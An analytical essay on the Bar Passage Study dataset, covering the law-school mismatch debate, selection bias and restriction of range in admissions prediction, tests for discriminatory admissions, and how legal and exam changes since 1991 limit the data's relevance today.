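Students with low scores did much worse at the more selective schools, while those with scores around 160 did about equally well at all three. Mismatch predicts this pattern. However, Little Rock's graduates took the Arkansas exam and the others took California's, so part of the difference may come from the exams. Comparing UCLA with Davis avoids that problem. Among examinees who scored 150 to 155, about 33 percent passed at UCLA and 65 percent at Davis. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the UCLA figure is based on only 27 people, whose undergraduate grades are unknown.

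Sander and Steinbuch also fitted logistic regressions to data on 3,656 examinees. They measured mismatch as the number of LSAT points a student scored below the class median, and counted everyone at or above the median as zero. In one model, a student 10 points below the median had about one eighth the odds of passing that a student with the same score had at a school where that score was the median. If the student at the median had an 80 percent chance of passing, the other would have about a 34 percent chance.

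That model does not allow for other differences between the schools. When Sander and Steinbuch added them, the estimated penalty for mismatch grew slightly, but UCLA students also had about 2.2 times the odds of Davis students with the same score and the same degree of mismatch. For the classes in the table, a student with a score below both medians would be 4 points further below the median at UCLA. The two effects nearly cancel:

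odds at UCLA ÷ odds at Davis ≈ 0.37 × 2.2 ≈ 0.8

By this calculation, a student with an 80 percent chance of passing at Davis would have about a 77 percent chance at UCLA. The true loss could be larger. Sander and Steinbuch suggest that UCLA's advantage may come from unrecorded strengths of its students, such as better writing, which a student admitted with a large preference might not share. The raw gap among the lowest scorers is also much wider than 3 points. Still, the mismatch coefficient alone overstates the loss the model predicts from choosing UCLA over Davis.

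According to the ABA Journal, Sander concludes from this work that mismatch explains two thirds to three quarters of the gap in bar passage between Black and white graduates, up from an earlier estimate of half. Race no longer predicts bar passage once the models include mismatch, LSAT scores and UGPA. But the models with UGPA cover only Davis and Little Rock, whose graduates took different exams. If a model leaves out which school a student attended, the effect of a harder exam in California could appear as mismatch. Including the school avoids this problem, but the estimate of mismatch then depends on how steeply pass rates fall as students' credentials drop below their school's median, and credentials might matter more at the low end for other reasons.

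Thaxton objected that adding mismatch to the models barely improves their predictions. The measure of fit that Sander and Steinbuch report rises only from 0.35 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sander replied that few students in the data are badly mismatched, so even a large effect on them would hardly change the overall fit. He is right, but having so few of these students also means that the estimate depends heavily on them.

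### Why one dataset supports opposite answers

The released BPS file gives each student's school cluster but not the school itself, and according to Sander a cluster contains between seven and fifty schools. A student with modest credentials in a selective cluster is probably at one of its less selective schools, and a matched student in the cluster below at one of its more selective ones. The two schools may therefore be quite similar, so comparing them could miss a harmful effect that a comparison of very different schools would find. This is a good reason not to treat Ho's results as proof that mismatch is absent.

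The small overlap in credentials between Black and white students creates a second difficulty. The data include few white students with low credentials at selective schools and few Black students with high credentials at less selective ones. Researchers can either compare only the few close matches, as Ho did, or use an equation to estimate the missing outcomes, as Sander did, but those estimates depend on the equation chosen.

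Students also chose their schools, and schools chose their students, for reasons that the file does not record. The likely error depends on which students a researcher compares:

| Comparison | What the file does not record | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white students with the same credentials | Other disadvantages that Black students face | Too much mismatch |
| Similar Black students in different tiers | Strengths that helped some into selective schools | Too little mismatch |
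| Students at their first and second choices | Strengths that earned scholarships at the second choice | Too much mismatch |

Finally, Ho notes that every school in the BPS used some form of affirmative action, so the file has no school without preferences to serve as a comparison. Even a perfect estimate of how a more selective school affects a student would therefore capture only part of the policy's effect, which also includes benefits after graduation. Wilkins (2005), in *A Systematic Response to Systemic Disadvantage*, considers it counterintuitive that Black graduates of highly ranked schools would be hurt on balance by their lower grades there. Sander thought Wilkins's reply was the strongest of those published with his own.

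### What data would settle it?

The ideal study would assign similar students to schools at random, but law schools are unlikely to allow that. A realistic alternative would follow everyone who applies to law school and record where they applied, which schools admitted them, what financial aid those schools offered, where they enrolled, and how they did on the bar exam. Researchers could then compare students who had the same offers but chose different schools.

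The records would need to include the name of the school, the state where each student took the bar exam, and the numerical score. Sander and Steinbuch explain that students with high LSAT scores pass at rates so close to 100 percent that a pass-or-fail result cannot show whether they learned more or less. The records should also include applicants and dropouts, because a policy can change who starts law school and who finishes.

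Bans on affirmative action offer another test. Brooks and colleagues have enrolment data for every law school since 1980. Linking such data to bar results before and after each ban would show whether the number of new Black lawyers rose or fell, without having to estimate how each student would have done at another school. The nationwide end of race-conscious admissions allows a further before-and-after comparison, but without unaffected states as a control.

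Sander has spent years trying to obtain better records. He and Steinbuch write that LSAC's original plan for the BPS included the mismatch question, and that former officials, speaking anonymously, told them LSAC dropped it after law school administrators objected. They accuse LSAC of deliberately crippling the data by removing the names of schools and states. But LSAC had promised schools confidentiality, and Sander and Steinbuch also report that schools feared lawsuits over their use of preferences. LSAC could have had both motives, and the missing names limit the data equally whichever was stronger.

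Sander and Steinbuch also say that the State Bar of California was favourably considering a joint study of mismatch in 2006 and 2007, until the Society of American Law Teachers and a group of California deans intervened. The organisation that coordinates bar exams nationally refused to release its data for this research. In an essay for the James G. Martin Center, *Law-School “Mismatch” Is Worse Than We Thought*, Sander describes suing the State Bar and other institutions with "very partial success". Sander and Steinbuch eventually obtained records on about 6,500 students from four law schools. The US Commission on Civil Rights supported Sander on disclosure, as did Vik Amar, a critic of the mismatch hypothesis who later became a law school dean.

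The most useful data would also raise privacy problems. Only nine UCLA examinees in Sander and Steinbuch's table had LSAT scores between 150 and 152. If a public file also gave race, undergraduate grades and year of graduation, a former classmate could easily identify one of them. Researchers could avoid this by analysing the full records in a secure facility and publishing only results for larger groups, but the bar authorities and law schools would first have to agree to share the records.

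## Could a model trained on it decide admissions fairly?

A model trained on the BPS alone could not decide admissions fairly. Several papers nevertheless treat the data as an admissions problem. Narla lists it under "legal admissions", and Bothmann and colleagues describe their results as evidence about college admissions, although both studies predict the bar result. They imply a policy of admitting the applicants with the best estimated chances of passing the bar. A school that tried this would need reliable predictions for every applicant, based only on what it knows when they apply, and a good reason to make bar passage the test of who deserves a place.

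### Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done

In *The Threat to Diversity in Legal Education*, Wightman (1997) analysed 90,335 people who applied to law school in the 1990–1991 application year, the year before the BPS students enrolled. About 57 percent received at least one offer. The other 39,000 or so did not go to law school that year, so they have no bar result. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe.

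Most of the missing outcomes belong to people with low scores. Wightman's figures for white applicants show how quickly the chance of an offer fell:

| LSAT score | White applicants with at least one offer |
|---|---|
| 45 or more | 93% |
| 40–44 | 87% |
| 35–39 | 74% |
| 30–34 | 47% |
| 25–29 | 26% |
| 20–24 | 15% |
| 15–19 | 7% |
| Below 15 | 0% |

This would do little harm if schools had chosen among low scorers at random, or only on features in the data, such as UGPA. But schools also read essays and references, which the BPS does not record. Wightman explains that low scorers who get in usually differ from those who don't, because the school has seen other evidence of their ability.

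Suppose 2,000 people apply to a law school. Admissions officers admit everyone with a high LSAT score, but admit low scorers only if the rest of their application is strong.

| Applicants | Number | Would pass the bar if admitted | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High LSAT, strong file | 200 | 198 (99%) | Yes |
| High LSAT, weak file | 800 | 752 (94%) | Yes |
| Low LSAT, strong file | 200 | 180 (90%) | Yes |
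| Low LSAT, weak file | 800 | 480 (60%) | No |

A model trained on the admitted students' LSAT scores and bar results predicts a 95 percent chance of passing for high scorers and 90 percent for low scorers. Among all low scorers who applied, only 660 of 1,000 would pass, so the model overestimates their chance of passing by 24 percentage points. The usual check on a test set would not reveal the error, because the test set also contains only admitted students, and 90 percent of the low scorers in it pass.

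If the school replaces its admissions officers with the model and admits everyone whose predicted chance of passing the bar is at least 85 percent, it will admit all 2,000 applicants. It will expect 1,850 of them to pass, but only 1,610 will.

The same mechanism can create a racial gap where none exists. Take 1,000 low-scoring applicants from each of two racial groups, both exactly like the low scorers in the table. The school admits only the strong files from group A, but admits the strong files and half of the weak ones from group B. Of the 600 people admitted from group B, 420 pass, or 70 percent. A model that uses race will therefore predict a 90 percent chance of passing for low scorers in group A and a 70 percent chance for those in group B, although 66 percent of the applicants in each group would pass.

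The few white students in the BPS who were admitted with very low credentials may have had unusual strengths, as Rothstein and Yoon suggested. If so, a model trained on the file would wrongly attribute the effect of those strengths to race.

A simple formula shows how little the data can settle:

pass rate of all applicants = share admitted × their pass rate + share rejected × the pass rate they would have had

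For white applicants with scores of 45 or more, the first share is 0.93. If 97 percent of those admitted passed, the rate for all such applicants must be between 90 and 97 percent, whatever the rejected ones would have done. For scores of 20 to 24, the share is 0.15. If 80 percent of those admitted passed, the rate for all applicants could be anything from 12 to 97 percent. (The pass rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone admitted went on to take the exam.)

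A better algorithm cannot narrow that range without further assumptions. A school could narrow it by admitting a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and following them to the bar exam. The SEAPHE file includes rejected applicants, but it has no bar results for anyone.

### Why scores look weaker among students than among applicants

Selection also affects how useful a feature appears. When schools choose people partly by their LSAT scores, the scores of those they admit vary less than those of all applicants. A feature that varies less has a lower correlation with later results, even if each extra point still makes the same difference to a student. This effect is called restriction of range.

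Wightman's figures show the effect. The standard deviation of LSAT scores was 6.3 points among white applicants and 5.1 among white students in the BPS, and 7.1 among Black applicants and 6.0 among Black students. Wightman also reports a median within-school correlation of 0.41 between LSAT scores and first-year law grades in 1990–1992, and regards that as an underestimate of how well the test would predict grades for everyone who applied.

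Psychologists have a standard correction for this problem:

corrected correlation = rk ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation among students and k is the standard deviation among applicants divided by that among students. In the BPS, LSAT scores correlate at 0.30 with passing at the first attempt. Their standard deviation is about 7.0 for all applicants, judging by the effect sizes Wightman reports, and 5.5 for exam takers. These values give a corrected correlation of about 0.37. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and selection on the LSAT alone. Neither assumption holds here, so 0.37 is only a rough guide.

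Schools also let a high LSAT score make up for a low UGPA, or the reverse. This weakens the correlation between the two measures, which is 0.38 among applicants but 0.25 among the exam takers in the BPS. When students who are weak on one measure tend to be strong on the other, each measure alone looks like a poorer predictor than it is. Finding that LSAT scores matter little in the BPS therefore does not show that they would matter little in choosing among applicants.

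### Law school grades arrive too late

The file includes law school grades, which applicants don't have yet, so an admissions office could never match the accuracy of a model trained on all the columns.

Two published models give some idea of how much difference this makes. One is Narla's, and the other is from *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, in which Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel predict bar passage using only information from before law school.

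| | Narla | Gaebler and Goel |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.872 (logistic regression), 0.878 (gradient boosting) | 0.79 (logistic regression) |
| Inputs | Race and probably law school grades | LSAT, UGPA, socioeconomic status, gender, race |
| Outcome | Probably the first-time pass | Eventual pass |
| Students | 18,692, probably all white or Black | About 23,000 |

Narla's models therefore misrank about 13 in every 100 pairs of one student who passed and one who failed, and Gaebler and Goel's misrank about 21. Law school grades probably explain much of the gap. Narla used a version of Le Quy and colleagues' copy, and the models' AUC is almost the same as the 0.870 that Wightman obtained from law school grades and LSAT scores. But Narla's study and Gaebler and Goel's also differ in outcome and sample, so the 0.08 difference in AUC does not measure how much grades improve prediction. Fitting the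 same model with and without grades, on the same students and outcome, would measure that.

Even 0.79 is probably more than a school could expect from these features today, because the model uses race, which US law schools are no longer allowed to weigh in admissions.

Wightman's 1997 article also indicates how limited the early information is, because LSAT score and UGPA predicted admission decisions much better than bar results. A formula based on these two measures had a correlation of 0.78 with schools' decisions on white applicants, while a formula based on the same measures had a correlation of only 0.30 with students' bar results. The second figure is low partly because almost 94 percent of that sample passed, which leaves little variation to predict.

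### Can pass rates reveal unfair admissions?

Researchers also use results like those in the BPS to judge decisions that people have already made. The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker introduced, compares how well the selected members of each group later perform. If admitted students from one group pass the bar more often than those from another, researchers using the test conclude that the school held the more successful group to a higher standard.

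The trouble is that the test looks at the average admitted student, while a standard applies to the last one admitted. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the school can estimate everyone's chance of passing:

| Chance of passing | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 |
| 95% | 60 | 20 |

The next table shows what happens under three admission rules.

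| Minimum chance required | Group A admitted | Group B admitted | Group A pass rate | Group B pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for both groups | 80% | 60% | 91% | 85% |
| 75% for A, 90% for B | 80% | 20% | 91% | 95% |
| 75% for A, 50% for B | 80% | 100% | 91% | 75% |

Under the first rule, the school treats both groups alike. The outcome test nevertheless indicates that the school favours group B, because that group's admitted students pass less often. The benchmark test, which compares admission rates, wrongly indicates that the school favours group A, because it admits fewer people from group B. Under the other two rules, both tests give the correct answer.

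Gaebler and Goel turn this observation into a rule: conclude that a school discriminates only when both tests agree. They prove that the conclusion is then correct if one assumption holds. Let R be an applicant's estimated chance of passing. As R rises, the share of applicants who belong to group B must move in only one direction:

P(G = B | R = r) always falls, or always rises, as r increases

(It may also stay level for a stretch, as it does between 60 and 80 percent in the example.) Under this assumption, one group has better prospects than the other wherever the school sets its cutoff. Suppose the school requires no more of group B than of group A. If B has the better prospects, the school must admit B at least as often as A, so the admission rates cannot suggest bias against B. If A has the better prospects, B's admitted students cannot pass more often than A's, so the pass rates cannot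 suggest bias against B either. The two tests can therefore both indicate bias against B only if the school requires more of B.

The assumption fails when strong and weak applicants are much easier to tell apart in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give the example of a lender that lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It lends to 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other, and the borrowers repay at rates of 62 and 67 percent, respectively. Both tests wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

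Gaebler and Goel ran simulations on four datasets, including the BPS, to see how often this might happen in practice. They estimated each person's chance of the outcome, then applied every combination of cut-offs to Black and white people, and again to Hispanic and white people. When the cut-offs were equal, the combined test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it did indicate discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group the simulated rule favoured.

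These results are good evidence that the combined test still works when the data depart modestly from its assumption. But they don't support conclusions about law schools' actual decisions, because the cut-offs were hypothetical and everyone in the data had already been admitted.

Wightman's applicant data make a rough comparison of real decisions possible:

| Group | Applicants with at least one offer | Exam takers who eventually passed |
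|---|---|---|
| White | 58.1% | 96.7% |
| Black | 48.5% | 77.6% |
| Asian American | 62.3% | 91.9% |

For Black and white applicants, the two tests disagree, so the combined test is inconclusive. Yet Wightman's comparison of applicants with similar records leaves little doubt that schools gave Black applicants a preference. Gaebler and Goel warn that their test detects fewer cases when the groups' underlying success rates are far apart, as they are on the bar exam.

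Although the tests agree, they are weak evidence that schools required less of Asian American applicants than of white applicants. Asian Americans submitted an average of 6.7 applications, compared with 4.8 for white applicants, which improved their chance of at least one offer. Schools accepted 26 percent of applications from each group. The two groups also tended to take exams of different difficulty, but the test requires an outcome that means the same thing for both.

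### Admission by numbers alone

Wightman also simulated admissions based only on LSAT scores and UGPA. For each of 173 schools, she fitted a logistic regression to the decisions on white applicants, used it to rank everyone who had applied there, and admitted people from the top until she reached the school's actual number of offers. The regressions predict admission rather than bar passage, but the simulation shows the effect of relying heavily on the two main pre-admission measures.

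| Group | Actually admitted | Admitted by numbers to a school they applied to | Admitted by numbers to any school |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,287 | 40,358 | 42,287 |
| Asian American | 2,312 | 1,493 | 2,026 |
| Hispanic | 1,351 | 700 | 974 |
| Mexican American | 629 | 260 | 439 |
| Black | 3,435 | 711 | 1,631 |

The last column uses the simpler method that Chambers and colleagues later repeated for other years. In the most selective cluster of schools, the number of Black applicants admitted would have fallen from 420 to 24. Using only UGPA would still have cut the total from 3,435 to 1,336.

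The middle column probably overstates the losses. Each school makes as many offers as before, but more of them go to the same high scorers, so the number of people with at least one offer falls from 50,640 to 43,777. Many of those high scorers would turn down all but one of their offers, and schools would then go further down their lists to fill their classes.

Wightman next looked at the BPS students whose schools would have rejected them under the formula. The table shows the share of graduates who eventually passed the bar, based on a slightly earlier version of the data than the 1998 report used.

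| Group | Formula would admit | Formula would reject |
|---|---|---|
| White | 96.6% of 14,904 | 93.3% of 3,731 |
| Asian American | 94.2% of 362 | 88.2% of 515 |
| Hispanic | 93.0% of 187 | 82.8% of 303 |
| Mexican American | 92.0% of 50 | 87.0% of 339 |
| Black | 90.2% of 123 | 72.9% of 1,179 |

Wightman concludes that a numbers-only policy would deny a legal education to many people who were fully capable of completing it and becoming lawyers. The pass rates support this. Across all seven groups in her data, the formula would have rejected 5,467 people who passed and 770 who failed, or about seven future lawyers for every failure. (Some of them could have found a place at another school.)

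The abstract of Wightman's article wrongly states that bar passage did not differ significantly between the minority students the formula would have accepted and those it would have rejected. The body of the article reports significant differences for most groups and describes them as small by the usual statistical convention. Among Black graduates, the difference was large in practical terms, since 27 percent of those the formula would have rejected failed the bar, compared with 10 percent of those it would have accepted.

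The figures also don't show whether a class chosen by numbers would have passed the bar more often overall. Other applicants would have taken the vacant places, including some of the 4,392 white applicants whom the formula would admit but every school had rejected. Those rejected applicants have no bar results, so the problem of selective labels applies here too.

### Is passing the bar the right goal?

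The historian Stephan Thernstrom criticized the study at length in *Diversity and Meritocracy in Legal Education* (1998). He accepts that ending racial preferences would greatly reduce the number of Black students admitted, but argues that Wightman's simulations exaggerate the fall because they consider only scores and grades, whereas schools could ignore race and still consider other factors. About 15 percent of the white applicants who were admitted would have been rejected on scores and grades alone. Whatever helped them, such as a disadvantaged background or a strong reference, would presumably have helped some Black applicants too.

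Wightman replied in *Through a Different Lens* that the models were meant to compare how schools treated similar applicants, not to describe a realistic policy. She added that including state of residence, family economic background, undergraduate college and major had not improved the predictions. Her claim about family background is hard to reconcile with the 1997 article. According to that article, this information existed only for enrolled students, so it could not be used in the models of applicants.

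Thernstrom is right that the simulation describes an extreme policy, but considering family background would probably not have changed the result much. Among white students, the formula would have rejected 20 percent of those from the highest socioeconomic category and 19 percent of those from the lowest, so schools do not seem to have given poorer applicants much preference. Black students from the highest category also averaged lower on the LSAT than white students from the lowest, 30.6 against 36.2. A preference for poorer applicants would therefore have been a weak substitute for a racial preference.

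Thernstrom's other main objection is that graduation and bar passage are "indefensibly crude dichotomous measures of achievement". He compares them to testing whether college athletes are fitter than other students by asking everyone to cover a mile in twenty minutes. Nearly everyone would pass, so the test would hide real differences. He would have preferred to see law school grades and class rank.

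Wightman answered that the right measure depends on the question. She wanted to know whether these students could enter the profession, which requires a law degree and a bar pass, not a high class rank. She also pointed out that LSAC had spent years trying to define success as a lawyer and had no generally accepted definition, and that grades are at best weakly linked to later success. To her, the important fact was that nearly three quarters of the Black graduates the formula would have rejected had passed the bar.

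Thernstrom had also suggested that eventual pass rates might hide people who passed only on a fifth or sixth attempt. This was very rare in the records. Of the 222 Black examinees who passed after failing at least once, 69 percent passed on the second attempt, 93 percent had passed by the third, and only three needed five or more attempts.

Wightman has the stronger argument if the question is who can become a lawyer. Thernstrom's objection is much stronger against a model that ranks applicants by their chance of passing, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't measure how good a lawyer someone will be. The model would rank an applicant with a 98 percent chance above one with a 95 percent chance, whatever else either might contribute to the school or the profession. Filling 100 places with the first kind of applicant instead of the second would produce three more passes if the predictions were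 exactly right. But in the invented example of selective labels, the predictions for low scorers were wrong by 24 points.

A school could instead ask only whether each applicant is likely enough to pass, then choose among the qualified on other grounds. At the start of the 1997 article, Wightman raised the choice between using scores to show that an applicant can do the work and treating the highest scorers as entitled to the places. Using a prediction as a minimum standard would avoid ranking people on tiny differences. The school would still have to decide how much risk of failure to accept on an applicant's behalf, and the standard would fall among low scorers, for whom the BPS predictions are least reliable.

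## Do records of the class of 1991 describe law schools today?

Black law graduates now pass the bar within two years at almost the same rate as in the BPS. The gap has narrowed because white graduates pass slightly less often than they did. The rules for admitting and licensing lawyers have changed much more than the pass rates.

### Pass rates then and now

The ABA, which accredits law schools, collects their bar results every year. Enjuris' *Examining Bar Exam Results by Race and Ethnicity* reproduces the ABA's counts for people who first took the exam in 2023 and for the class that graduated in 2021. The ABA Journal's *First-time bar pass rates hit 82%, AccessLex study says* gives first-time pass rates for 2024 from AccessLex, a nonprofit that publishes data on legal education.

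| Group | BPS, first-time | 2023, first-time | 2024, first-time | BPS, eventual | Class of 2021, within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 84.5% | 87% | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| Asian | 80.7% | 74.0% | 81% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| Hispanic | 74.6% | 70.9% | 75% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Native American | 66.4% | 68.3% | 64% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Black | 61.4% | 58.1% | 65% | 77.6% | 77.9% |

(The BPS figures for Hispanic examinees combine Wightman's three Hispanic groups.)

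The Black first-time pass rate rose by about 7 points between 2023 and 2024, more than either year's rate differs from the BPS rate. Tiffane Cochran, AccessLex's head of research, attributes the overall rise in 2024 to the unusually strong credentials of students who entered in 2021. A single year's rate is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and following one class through both first-time and eventual passage is safer. For 2021 graduates, National Jurist's *Differences among law school applicants remain largely unchanged, AccessLex says* reports a gap between white and Black graduates of 24 points on the first attempt and 15 points within two years. In the BPS, the gaps were 30.5 and 19 points.

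The newest overall bar pass rates are 84.1 percent for first-time takers in 2025 and 92.15 percent within two years for 2023 graduates, according to the ABA Journal's *Bar pass rates increased in 2025, new ABA data shows*. The corresponding BPS rates were higher, at 88.6 and 94.8 percent.

These comparisons are reasonable but not exact. LSAC followed BPS graduates for up to five sittings, or about two years, which is close to the ABA's two-year limit. The ABA's coverage is better, since schools found bar information for 99 percent of 2023 graduates, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated ABA Bar Data*, while LSAC found a result for 93 percent of BPS graduates. But the schools report their own results, and the University of Baltimore had to correct figures it submitted that put it below the ABA's accreditation threshold, which requires 75 percent of a school's examinees to pass within two years.

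"First-time" also has more than one meaning. For 2024, the ABA's first-time pass rate is 83 percent, while AccessLex's *Legal Education Data Deck* (2026), using the bar examiners' data, gives 80 percent for graduates of ABA-approved schools. The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026) explains that each state's count considers only attempts in that state, so New Jersey can count someone who already failed in New York as a first-time taker.

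Like the BPS, these tables exclude people who leave law school before graduating. AccessLex reports that students of colour made up 37 percent of first-year students in 2024–25 but 46 percent of those who left after that year without transferring.

Selection before law school has changed more. In the year before the BPS students enrolled, 58 percent of white applicants and 48.5 percent of Black applicants received at least one offer. In 2024 the figures were 79 and 45 percent, according to AccessLex's *Legal Education Data Deck* (2025). A new study of bar results would therefore miss a much smaller share of white applicants than the BPS did, but a slightly larger share of Black applicants. Competition has since increased, and the overall admission rate in 2025 was 65 percent, the lowest since 2006 (AccessLex 2026).

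### Do grades and test scores still predict the same things?

Law school grades are still the best predictor of the bar result. Taylor, Scott and Jackson (2021), in *It's Not Where You Start, It's How You Finish*, studied almost 5,000 people who graduated from 20 law schools in 2018 and 2019. A rise of one standard deviation in first-year grades was associated with odds of passing at the first attempt about 5 times as high (a 402 percent increase). Wightman's figure was 4.87 times for one unit of final law school grades, which is about a standard deviation. The two models differ in their other features, but the similar results for classes that graduated about 25 years apart suggest this relationship is fairly stable.

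Taylor and colleagues also found that, among graduates with below-average grades in their first semester, those whose grades never rose had a 25 percent chance of passing the bar, while those whose grades rose by the average amount, about 0.17 grade points, had a 43 percent chance. This is a reason to tutor students after a poor start, but it doesn't prove that tutoring works, because the students who improved may have had more time to study. Graduates who spent more than 21 hours a week caring for dependants or working outside law had lower odds of passing. The common copies of the BPS have no column for either activity.

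A larger AccessLex study, *Predicting Bar Success* (2024), used records of nearly 20,000 people from 39 law schools to ask how LSAT scores and UGPA come to be related to bar results. It used mediation analysis, which divides a relationship into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through first-year law grades

The study found that first-year grades account for 73 percent of the LSAT's effect on bar passage and 81 percent of UGPA's. To use invented numbers, the LSAT share would be 73 percent if ten extra points added 1.0 to the logarithm of a student's odds of passing, but only 0.27 among students with the same first-year grades. The study's result agrees with Wightman's finding that UGPA adds almost nothing once a model includes law school grades and LSAT scores.

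The study concludes that predicting bar passage from LSAT scores and UGPA understates the part law schools play in preparing students. That may be true, but the percentages don't show it. First-year exams and the bar exam probably test many of the same skills, so a student who arrives with those skills will do well on both wherever they study. Mediation analysis would attribute the student's bar result to first-year grades even if the school had taught the student nothing.

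### What schools' averages cannot show about their students

Devito, Hample and Lain, in *Examining the Bar Exam*, used public data on whole schools instead. They studied the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which most states have adopted. Schools with a higher share of Black or Hispanic students in their entering classes had lower first-time pass rates three years later, even after accounting for UGPA, LSAT scores, region and school tier. They argue that the exam itself may be part of the cause.

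A pattern across schools need not hold among the students within each school. Suppose 10 percent of students at one school are Black and 85 percent of every racial group passes the bar, while at another school half the students are Black and 70 percent of every group passes. The school with more Black students has the lower pass rate, but neither school has a racial gap. The difference in pass rates between the schools could come from teaching, money or how many students have to work.

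Controlling for a school's median LSAT score leaves another gap in the argument, because two schools with the same median can have very different numbers of students far below it. Devito and colleagues acknowledge that school-level results may miss such factors and call for a study of individual students. Their finding is a good reason to scrutinize the bar exam, but it does not show that a Black and a white candidate with the same preparation would get different results.

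### The 2023 ruling and models that use race

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The ruling rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applies to private universities that take federal money. Admissions officers may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but the Court warned universities not to use essays to bring back the practices it had ruled unlawful.

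Many fairness methods tested on the BPS would now be unlawful, or at least legally risky, if an admissions office used them. The table gives a likely reading of the ruling, which did not concern algorithms.

| How the method uses race | Example | Likely position in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| As an input to each prediction | Kusner and colleagues' full model | Unlawful |
| To set a separate cut-off for each group | Narla's use of ThresholdOptimizer | Unlawful |
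| To compare each student with their own group's average | Kusner and colleagues' Fair Add model | Unlawful |
| Only in training, with one rule for everyone afterwards | Coston's adversarial training | Unsettled |
| Only to measure gaps in the results | Any audit by group | Probably lawful |

The Fair Add model belongs in this list even though its purpose is to remove the influence of race. It needs an applicant's race to calculate the residuals, and it gives different predictions to two people of different races with otherwise identical records.

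The hardest case to judge is a method that uses race only in training. Every applicant faces the same formula, but the developer chose that formula partly for its racial effects, and the Supreme Court has said that universities may not do indirectly what they may not do directly. In 2024 the Court declined to review an appeals court decision upholding race-neutral admission rules at a selective Virginia high school. The school board had adopted the rules partly to widen the school's intake. The Court's refusal set no precedent, so a law school could not safely rely on it.

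The ruling was about admissions, but Title VI also covers a university's other programmes, so a lower threshold for offering tutoring to one racial group would probably face a legal challenge. Offering tutoring to everyone below a single threshold would avoid this.

According to AccessLex, Black students made up about 8 percent of first-year law students nationally in 2023 and again in 2024, the first year after the ruling. Rounding could hide a modest fall, but not one of 30 to 40 percent, which is how much Chambers and colleagues expected the number of new Black lawyers to fall if preferences ended. One class is too little evidence to reject their forecast, because schools may have found other ways to admit some of the same students, and nobody will know how many students in that class become lawyers until about 2029.

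### A different entrance test and a different bar exam

The LSAT has changed since 1991 in content as well as scale. In August 2024 it dropped the logic puzzles known as "logic games", so a weight estimated from BPS scores would not carry over even after converting the scale. LSAT scores are still related to race. In 2023, more than 40 percent of white and Asian applicants scored at least 160, compared with less than 20 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants, according to AccessLex.

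Not every applicant has an LSAT score now. The ABA's accreditation rules have long required an admission test, but schools may accept others, such as the GRE, and since late 2024 they have been able to ask permission to drop the requirement. *Law School Diversity Stalls as Racial Gaps in Admission and Bar Passage*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reports that some have dropped it. If applicants can choose whether to submit a score, those with low scores are more likely to leave it out. A researcher who then deletes incomplete rows, as someone seems to have done with the common copies of the BPS, would remove applicants who are probably not typical of the rest.

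The bar exam itself is in the middle of a change. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the UBE, is replacing it with the NextGen UBE, which puts more emphasis on practical skills. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists six states and four island jurisdictions as using the new exam in July 2026. They account for only about 6 percent of the examinees in the table. These are the first-time pass rates in five of the states:

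| State | July 2025, old exam | July 2026, NextGen |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 66% | 71% |
| Idaho | 83% | 87% |
| Maryland | 76% | 85% |
| Missouri | 87% | 85% |
| Oregon | 79% | 90% |

The pass rate rose in four of these five jurisdictions, but fell in 33 of the 42 that kept their older exams and reported both years. The new exam may be easier to pass, but the states also had to set new passing scores for it, and some may have chosen a more lenient standard. NCBE warns against comparing scores on the two exams because they use different scales.

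The sixth state is Washington, which had to scrap its first NextGen sitting, according to *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026). The NCBE table still shows 280 Washington examinees for July 2026, down from 780 a year earlier, so the table's pass rate for the state probably leaves out many candidates.

Even on the old UBE, the passing score varied by jurisdiction. A score of 265 was enough in Alabama, which required 260, but not in Texas, which required 270.

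### Becoming a lawyer without the exam

Wightman treated an eventual pass as entry to the profession, but some graduates now enter it without passing the bar exam. The Washington State Bar Association's *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* describes these alternatives as of mid-2026. Wisconsin and New Hampshire have licensed some graduates without the exam for many years, and Oregon's supreme court approved a route based on supervised practice in 2023. Arizona, Utah and South Dakota have also adopted plans, and Minnesota, Connecticut, Delaware and New Mexico are considering them.

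Washington's plan was still before the state's supreme court. Candidates would complete 825 hours of paid work under an experienced lawyer and submit a portfolio, which would include legal memoranda and their supervisor's assessments of client interviews. The association hopes to accept applications from early 2027. It argues that the bar exam is a poor measure of competence and that it excludes disproportionate numbers of people from marginalised groups. (It is promoting its own proposal, so this is one side of the argument.)

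So far these routes hardly affect the national figures. TaxProf Blog reports that including them raises the two-year rate for 2023 graduates from 92.15 to 92.25 percent. If more graduates use these routes, a dataset that records only pass or fail would either omit those lawyers or count them as people who never passed. The people who still take the exam might also differ from earlier test takers, because candidates who expect to fail would have the most reason to choose another route.

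### Which results carry over?

Mathematical results about fairness measures, such as the conflict between perfect accuracy and demographic parity, do not depend on the age of the data. Tests on the BPS also still provide information about the algorithms tested. For example, if a penalty makes a model predict a pass for nearly everyone when 95 percent of people pass, developers should expect the same problem on other data with similar proportions.

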